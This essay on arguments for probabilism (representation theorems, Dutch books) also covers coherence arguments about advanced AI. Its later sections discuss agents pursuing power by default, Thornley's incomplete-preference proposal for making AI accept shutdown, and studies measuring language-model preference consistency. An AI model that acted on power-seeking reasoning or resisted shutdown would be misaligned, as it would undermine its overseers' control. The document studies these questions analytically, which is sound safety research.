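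The uniqueness part of the theorem does not rule out Maurice. As Elliott explains, a uniqueness result holds only relative to a decision rule. Savage proved that only one probability function represents an agent's preferences if the agent maximizes expected utility, but Maurice follows another rule.

Hájek (2008) uses such examples in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* to construct a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. If a person's preferences obey the axioms, we can represent the person as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, as Maurice's do. If people really had whatever degrees of belief we could represent them as having, it would follow that a rational person's degrees of belief break those laws. The two arguments have the same form, so a probabilist needs some reason to favour Leonard's representation.

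### Reasons to favour Leonard's representation

*Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) discusses Patrick Maher's 1993 view that probabilities and utilities are a device for interpreting preferences. On this view, an interpretation is correct if it makes good sense of the preferences and better sense than any competitor. Expected utility fits perfectly when the preferences obey the axioms, but so does Maurice's rule. Maher therefore needs another way to rank the interpretations.

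Simplicity is the obvious candidate, since Leonard multiplies without first having to subtract. Zynda shares Maher's view of the purpose of probabilities, and is willing to choose between the representations on practical grounds. But if a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability only because we chose the more convenient numbers, it is hard to see how breaking those laws could be irrational. A realist about belief could instead treat simplicity as evidence of truth, as scientists do with theories about things they cannot observe. The simplest theory must then fit all the evidence about what people believe, including evidence other than their preferences.

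Christensen gives examples of confidence affecting people in ways that don't depend on a choice between options. Low confidence can make an athlete perform badly. A film character grows more afraid as he becomes more confident that a stranger is in the house, and patients who are confident that their medicine works tend to get better. An interpretation that fits a person's preferences perfectly could therefore fit her fears and inferences badly.

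These examples also count against the view that having a credence consists in being disposed to have certain preferences. Ramsey set aside other aspects of belief because he was interested in belief as a basis of action. Christensen answers that the same state of belief affects both our actions and our emotions. The belief that makes us afraid of the intruder also makes us willing to bet that he is there. Christensen also thinks that someone could care about less and less, until she had no preferences left, and still have beliefs.

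Meacham and Weisberg turn the difficulty into a dilemma. On the first horn, the Reality Condition is an empirical claim. Experiments on the Allais problem and preference reversals suggest that people regularly violate the axioms, so psychologists have no evidence about the minds of those who obey them. Christensen argues that even good evidence would not be enough. If researchers found that only people with paranoid delusions had preferences obeying the axioms, we would not conclude that rationality requires paranoid delusions.

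Suppose the Reality Condition is true by definition, because "credences" just means the probabilities that the theorem assigns. Then only people who obey the axioms have credences, and those credences always obey the laws of probability. Nobody could violate probabilism, so it would give no guidance. The weaker claim that we should act as if our credences obeyed the laws says little more than that our preferences should obey the axioms, which was a premise. It would also permit the behaviour of a man Meacham and Weisberg describe, who wants nothing more than to drink a glass of whisky but pours it down the sink, as long as some possible expected-utility maximizer would do the same.

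### Are the rival scales only notation?

Perhaps Leonard and Maurice have the same beliefs and we have merely described them in different units. Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, treats the range from 0 to 1 as a convention rather than a demand of rationality, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. This answers Maurice's case well, because subtracting 1 from each of his degrees of belief and dividing the result by 9 gives Leonard's. Elliott points out that probabilism requires only that some probability function accurately represent a rational person's credences, and that it allows other accurate representations.

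The answer is less convincing for a scale that Meacham and Weisberg propose:

f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, with certainty at infinity.

On this scale, each face of the die gets −0.8 and an even number gets 0. The scale preserves the order of Leonard's credences but changes the distances between them. His credences of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are equally spaced, while f turns them into 0, 2 and infinity. If f is also mere notation, the only real facts about a person's credences are which propositions she finds more likely than others.

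Zynda accepts this consequence because he counts as real only what all representations of the same preferences share. Meacham and Weisberg object that we then cannot say that someone finds one thing much more likely than another. We choose immediately between staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 and staking it on George W. Bush being an alien, but we take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney as the alien, presumably because those two credences are closer together.

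Probabilism would also become weaker, because its addition rule would survive only in the non-numerical, comparative version that Savage derived from the sure-thing principle. Meacham and Weisberg find this rule more plausible than the preference axioms from which the argument derives it. In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott argues that realists need an account of when two representations are notational variants, because without one it is unclear what a probabilistic representation amounts to.

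Christensen replaces the Reality Condition with a norm. A rational agent would rather receive a prize if B happens than the same prize if A happens if and only if she finds B more probable. Savage used this connection to define "more probable", but Christensen allows that people's preferences and beliefs can fail to match, and calls this irrational. A fault in an agent's preferences can then be a sign of a fault in her beliefs. But the norm concerns only which event she finds more probable, so credences on the scale f satisfy it as well as Leonard's do. It therefore establishes the order of a rational person's credences, and a probabilist who wants the numerical addition rule must still explain why the distances on Leonard's scale are the right ones.

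### The Dutch book

The Dutch-book argument assumes that credences are numbers and connects them with betting prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and will pay $0.60 for a bet on either that returns $1 if it wins. She buys both bets for $1.20. Exactly one wins, so she gets back $1 and loses $0.20 whatever the weather.

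The Dutch-book theorem says that someone can make such a book against any prices that break the laws of probability. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, sketches the proof law by law:

- A price below 0. An agent who values a bet at −$0.10 will pay someone $0.10 to take it from her, and may have to pay out $1 as well.
- A price other than $1 for a bet on a logical truth. At $0.90, she sells for $0.90 a bet that is certain to cost her $1. At $1.10, she buys it and loses $0.10.
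- Prices that break the addition rule. Suppose that a ball cannot be both red and blue, and that she values a bet on red at $0.30, a bet on blue at $0.30 and a bet on "red or blue" at $0.50. She buys the two separate bets for $0.60 and sells the combined one for $0.50. Whatever she wins on a separate bet she owes on the combined one, so she is down $0.10.

An agent who thinks a price is fair will sell at that price as well as buy. If the forecaster in the first example sells both of her bets, she collects $1.20, pays out $1 and gains $0.20 for certain. Hájek calls such a set of bets a "Czech book". Anyone whose prices break the laws of probability is open to a guaranteed gain as well as a guaranteed loss, so one could argue in the same way that we ought to break the laws.

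Hájek restores the asymmetry by considering all the bets an agent finds fair or favourable, including any at a better price than her own. Someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain will buy a $1 bet on rain for $0.50 and a $1 bet on no rain for $0.30, paying $0.80 for a certain $1. Fair-or-favourable bets can guarantee anyone a gain, but they can guarantee a loss only to people whose credences break the laws of probability.

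### The converse theorem and the package principle

That last claim depends on the converse Dutch-book theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. They showed that if an agent's prices satisfy the laws of probability, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Each fair bet has an expected value of zero, and the expected value of a finite set of bets is the sum of their expected values. A set that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected value, so it cannot consist only of fair or favourable bets. Hájek stresses that the Dutch-book argument would be worthless without this result. If agents who obey the laws of probability could also be made to lose for certain, that vulnerability would be no reason to obey them.

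The argument also assumes that the agent will take the bets together. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) separates two assumptions. The first is that an agent with credence p in a proposition ought to pay p times the stake for a bet on it. The second, the package principle, is that if she ought to pay $X for one bet and $Y for another, she ought to pay $(X + Y) for both.

The package principle can fail because money is not always worth the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He may accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would mean walking home. Placing one bet can also change the value of another. Hájek may be confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so a bet on Labour makes a bet on her mood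 less attractive.

The principle is even less plausible for infinitely many bets. Hájek recounts a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve has to leave the Garden only if she takes infinitely many. Each further piece is worth taking, but taking all of them is a disaster. This matters for Dutch-book arguments that extend the addition rule to infinitely many propositions, but not for arguments for the ordinary laws, which need only finitely many bets.

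Christensen removes the first kind of interference by considering a "simple agent", who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. Yet even she can avoid the Dutch book. Suppose she has bought the bet on rain, which she values at $0.60, and someone offers her the bet on no rain. Holding both bets would guarantee her $1, which is only $0.40 more than the first bet is worth to her, so if she considers her total holdings, she will not pay $0.60 for the second. Schwarz makes the general point that an agent who cares about the net outcome of all her transactions has no clear reason to make each of the trades in the book.

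Maher asked how one could defend the package principle without assuming the addition rule, which the argument is supposed to prove. Christensen relies on a more general intuition that beliefs should fit together, which appeals even to people who have no opinion about the addition rule. The simple agent's prices give this intuition some support. She would pay $0.60 for a bet on no rain if she owned nothing and $0.40 if she owned the bet on rain, although a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases. But someone who doubts the addition rule could accept these prices and deny that they are irrational.

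### The book as a symptom

If the loss is only a symptom, many practical objections do not apply to the argument, such as that a person can refuse to bet or may live where nobody makes books against people. Even a real loss would not necessarily reveal a mistake in her beliefs. In an example of Christensen's that Hájek repeats, a Thought Police tortures everyone whose credences break the laws of probability. Obeying those laws would then be prudent, but this would not make them laws of rational belief.

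Ramsey mentioned the Dutch book only in passing, after saying that the choices of a person who broke the laws of probability would depend on the wording of her options. Brian Skyrms and other philosophers read Ramsey as using the book to dramatize this inconsistency. Armendt (1993) develops the idea in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* and describes the fault as a divided mind that gives one option two different values.

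The forecaster's bet on rain, for example, looks fair if she thinks of it as a certain payment of $0.60 for a $1 prize that she has credence 0.6 of winning. If she instead thinks of it as a gain of $0.40 if it rains and a loss of $0.60 if it does not, her credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain give 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.60 = −$0.12, and she should refuse. The standard argument uses only the first calculation. Brian Hedden has objected that its rule for fair prices already assumes part of the conclusion, that credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. On the second calculation, she would pay at most $0.50 for each bet and would lose nothing by buying both. Her readiness to switch between the calculations is a clearer fault than the $0.20 she would lose by buying both bets at $0.60 each.

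Someone can break the laws of probability without valuing the same bet differently when it is worded differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem because she has not heard that anyone proved it. She can price bets on the theorem consistently, and her doubt seems reasonable given what she knows. Probabilists usually reply that their thesis describes an ideal agent, who knows all logical truths.

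Christensen goes further than Ramsey and argues that a Dutch book reveals a fault in the beliefs themselves. He claims that a simple agent's credences justify her in regarding certain bets as fair, so if those bets guarantee a loss, something is wrong with the credences. He then infers that the same credences would be faulty in an agent with other values, or with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this inference because credences justify a bet only in combination with preferences, and the fault may lie in the combination. The Dutch book therefore gives stronger support to a conclusion about credences that guide choices than to one about credences in general.

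### The two arguments compared

| | Representation-theorem argument | Dutch-book argument |
|---|---|---|
| Takes as given | Axioms about preference, including structural ones | Numerical credences and a rule that turns them into fair prices |
| Connects belief with preference by | The Reality Condition or Christensen's norm | The rule for fair prices |
| Assumes about money | Nothing, because the theorem derives utilities | Every dollar has the same value, or the bets pay in utility |
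| Assumes about combining bets | Nothing beyond the axioms | The package principle |
| Concludes about credences | They should obey the laws of probability | The same |
| Concludes about preferences | They should maximize expected utility | They should not make a set of bets acceptable that guarantees a loss |

The Dutch-book argument needs fewer assumptions about preference than the representation-theorem argument and, unlike Savage's theorem, can apply to any proposition one could bet on. To avoid the problems with money, its defenders often set the stakes in utility. But Hájek points out that utility is usually defined by a representation theorem, which already provides an argument for probabilism, so the bets may be superfluous. The representation-theorem argument needs no package principle, but it has to explain why anyone's credences should match the probabilities in the representation.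 Secchi (2014), in *The main two arguments for probabilism are flawed*, rejects both arguments on the grounds that the Dutch-book argument has an ad hoc premise and the representation-theorem argument has an invalid step.

Joyce's 1998 accuracy argument uses the distance of credences from the truth instead of preferences. The ideal credence is 1 in a true proposition and 0 in a false one, and a standard measure adds up the squared distances from these ideals. On this measure, credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain score 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each score 0.50, so they are closer to the truth in either case.

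## Must advanced AI systems maximize expected utility?

Probabilists argue about what rational people should believe. Some AI safety researchers use the same mathematics to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. Their coherence argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Unless we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if an available alternative is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
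- Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
- We will therefore be able to represent such systems as maximizing expected utility.

The conclusion matters because many researchers expect agents with almost any final goal to find power useful. Tarsney (2025) examines this idea in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assuming that agents maximize expected utility. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and doubts that the coherence argument justifies it.

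### Pizza, fruit and hospital budgets

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro put forward an early version of the argument in 2007. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) explains the idea with an example about pizza. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. She pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and a penny less. Such a series of trades is called a money pump. The agent's preferences permit each trade, but together the trades leave the agent with something worse than it could have kept.

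Inconsistent rates of exchange also lead to waste. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a hospital administrator who can spend money to save ten-year-olds or seventy-year-olds. If no single exchange rate between the two groups fits all the administrator's choices, the same budget could have saved more people in one group and no fewer in the other.

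### What the cited theorems prove

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. Thornley hopes to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they accept being shut down, but the coherence argument would rule out such preferences.

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey derive a representation from axioms about preference, and do not involve dominated strategies. The Dutch-book theorem concerns guaranteed losses, but it restricts only credences, so someone whose credences obey the laws of probability can still have circular preferences about pizza.

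The complete class theorem comes closer. It concerns policies, which specify what to do given each possible observation. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability function that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Suppose Savage's walker can take an umbrella (utility 5 in any weather), nothing (0 in rain, 10 in dry weather), or a leaky poncho (2 in rain, 6 in dry weather). No probability of rain makes the poncho the best choice, and tossing a coin between the umbrella and nothing has a higher expected utility than the poncho both in rain (2.5) and in dry weather (7.5).

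But this calculation starts from utilities, so the walker must already have complete and transitive preferences. The theorem cannot show that an agent without such preferences would pursue a dominated strategy.

### A money pump for completeness

An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album, and would still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. Call the egg with the dollar A, the egg alone A−, and the album B. She prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between A and B and between A− and B.

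The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such preferences in 1997. The woman starts with A. She may trade it for B, because she does not prefer A to B. She may then trade B for A−, because she does not prefer B to A−. If she makes both trades, she has lost a dollar for nothing.

Unlike the pizza eater, she has no strict preference for making either trade. Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option if you strictly prefer something you have turned down. She has turned down A, so she refuses A− and keeps the album.

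Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down A and must then choose between X and Y, and the policy forbids X because X is worse than A. Choosing Y would go against her preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then Y would also be worse than A, and she would have foreseen that turning down A could lead only to something worse. If she lacks this foresight, we can blame any loss on her ignorance instead of her preferences.

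The policy makes her choices depend on the past. She refuses to trade the album for the egg if she gave up the egg and the dollar to get the album, but may accept if she had the album all along. An expected-utility maximizer, as Tarsney describes it, ranks its remaining options without regard to its past choices. A money pump for completeness works only against agents that ignore their past in the same way, and the coherence argument does not show that advanced AI systems will do so.

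The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book defends all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with money pumps and related arguments. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps. Even if the axioms are requirements of rationality, as he argues, it doesn't follow that AI systems will satisfy them.

### Contracts and definitions

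John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that preferential gaps are wasteful. Their example is an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth had earlier written that there was nothing wrong with such an agent. He and Lorell now argue that it can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it commits itself to more complete ones.

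We can picture such an agent as a committee of two that makes a trade only if neither member objects. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades the committee is offered. One is worth 5 to the first member and −1 to the second, and the other reverses these values. If they vote after the toss, one member always objects and both get 0. If they agree before the toss to accept either trade, each can expect 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.

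An agent that refuses every trade across a gap can miss out on gains. But it has no preference against these trades, so it can plan to accept them without filling the gap. If it can choose between plans by tossing coins, any plan that no other plan beats for both members will maximize some weighted sum of their utilities. An efficient administrator's choices fit some exchange rate in the same way. An observer could then think the agent's preferences are complete. The difference would show up over several decisions, because the agent could use different weights each time, while an expected-utility maximizer has to keep the same utility function.

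Other critics complain that Thornley is arguing over a definition. He defines a coherence theorem as one that proves the first premise, whereas Yudkowsky uses the term for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency, and there are many such results. Thornley replies that, whatever they are called, none of them establishes the premise that the coherence argument needs. The critics also object that hardly anyone believes a powerful AI system must satisfy the axioms even in situations that will never arise.

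### Would competition remove exploitable systems?

The philosopher Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the argument fails, but for different reasons. Bales accepts that there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds none for continuity. The closest thing to one involves an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. As long as A minus a penny is still better than B, the agent will pay a penny to avoid a risk of C, whether that risk is one in ten or one in a million. This is not a guaranteed loss, though it may seem foolish, because the penny buys protection from C.

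Bales also doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. A money pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences and has both the means and the wish to exploit them. Such a person could often use fraud or threats instead, and consistent preferences don't protect against those. Consistency also requires computation, and maximizing expected utility over a detailed model of the world requires an impractical amount of it.

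Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that pressure to make AI systems competent will probably push them towards behaving like expected-utility maximizers, especially in common situations where someone might exploit them. Levine (2026) similarly suggests in *Math for AI Safety* that competition may gradually favour agents that we can model as maximizing an objective. Levine adds that developers usually train AI agents by scoring their actions with a numerical reward, but that the trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their goal.

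### Goals and the twitching creature

Even if the coherence argument succeeded, we might learn very little from its conclusion. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over complete histories of the world. For example, a creature that twitches on the ground maximizes the function that assigns 1 to histories in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. The pizza eater's trades also maximize a utility function if she values pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence therefore does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, such as gathering resources or pursuing the same outcome in different situations.

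Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an argument can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out. She also distinguishes an agent's behaviour from the preferences that produce it. Suppose an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening visits only. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. This sequence is ideal under some utility function. But if the assistant wants the user to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

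Grace expects such corrections to make agents waste less effort and so pursue their goals more forcefully. An agent that trades a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to come to prefer one particular sequence of trades. Grace does not know how strong this pressure is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, as their choices among Allais's tickets show, and the reasoning may not apply to a system without anything like preferences.

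### Consistency in language models

Researchers have begun to measure how consistent the preferences of large language models are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models, including GPT-4o, to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in reverse order, then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ². In their statistical model, the probability of choosing x over y is

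Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as the models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Their utilities for lotteries also came closer to the expected utility of the prizes, and in open-ended questions they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Developers have since replaced these models. The method also has trouble detecting preferential gaps, because a model had to answer "A" or "B" each time. Mazeika and colleagues took decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but testing for completeness requires checking whether slightly improving one option creates a preference.

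Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did vary the options. They wrote 100 ladders of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one below, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed on a ladder and an alternative if it never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. On average, models passed in 59.5% of cases, although they picked the higher rung 97.3% of the time when comparing two rungs directly. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, while letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped considerably:

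| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning did not help every model, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is strict, since one changed answer in twenty can make a model fail. In most cases the choices still tended to favour higher rungs. A model passes if it chooses all rungs equally often, so preferential gaps do not explain the failures.

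*Utility Engineering* treats consistent preferences as a sign of values that guide decisions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences also motivate effort. Utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know the outcomes preferred the entry written for the higher-utility one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

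The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to try hard. A model that doubted the sponsor existed would have little reason to try harder, even if it maximized expected utility. But entries written for harmful causes won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for no stated cause, so the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

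### Tests based on representation theorems

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) reports that violations were widespread, though models that reasoned longer did better. The models also showed the common aversion to unknown probabilities that Ellsberg described.

Savage's axioms cover every possible act, but researchers can ask a model only finitely many questions. Andrews therefore proposes three tests based on theorems about finite sets of answers.

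The test of beliefs, based on a theorem by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, looks for Dutch books. A researcher asks for the probabilities of related events and calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. For the forecaster with credence 0.6 in both rain and no rain, that profit would be 10 cents.

The test of preferences uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat and asks the model to spend a budget at various prices. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the model spends $10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. When the prices are reversed, it spends $10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so no utility function that favours more food fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we count a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80% of the budget, so the model scores 0.8 on a scale where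 1 means fully consistent.

The test of beliefs and preferences together uses a theorem that Federico Echenique and Kota Saito proved in 2015. Suppose a claim that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if it is dry costs 40 cents. With $10, a model buys 12 rain claims and 7 dry ones. With $100 and the prices reversed, it buys 70 rain claims and 120 dry ones. These choices pass Afriat's test, because the model could not have afforded the larger set the first time. But if each extra dollar is worth no more than the last, the first choice maximizes expected utility only if rain has a probability of at least 60%, and the second only if dry weather has a probability of at least 60%. Both cannot be true, so the choices fail the joint test. Andrews found no study that had applied this test to language models.

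If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it violates that standard of rationality, but it may still have absurd beliefs or terrible goals. Andrews also suggests using the scores as penalties during training, which would let developers directly create the pressure towards consistency that Grace describes.

### From answers to inner workings

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that a language model has a stable utility function. Many utility functions can fit the same finite set of answers. Two systems can also make the same choices by different internal processes, as with Zynda's Leonard and Maurice.

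A model's internal activity provides another kind of evidence. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear predictors to estimate a model's utilities from this activity, and in larger models the estimates were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the model's choices. The activity therefore contains information about what the model will choose. This does not show that the model chooses by consulting a utility function, because a predictor can pick up information that the model does not use to decide.

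If we know an agent's goal, its choices can reveal a good deal about its beliefs. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that uses the points at which an agent switches actions. Suppose an agent tries to cure patients who each have one of two hidden conditions, and each of its two treatments works on only one condition. Experimenters vary the share of patients with the first condition, and the agent switches treatments when that share reaches 25%. The agent therefore acts as if 0.25 times the first treatment's cure rate equals 0.75 times the second's, which would make the first treatment three times as effective on the patients it can help.

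This is Ramsey's method again, with the utilities known in advance. The theorem does not show how the agent stores such a belief, or whether it does. If we do not know the goal, the agent might instead switch at 25% because it thinks the treatments are equally effective and cares three times as much about curing patients with the first condition.
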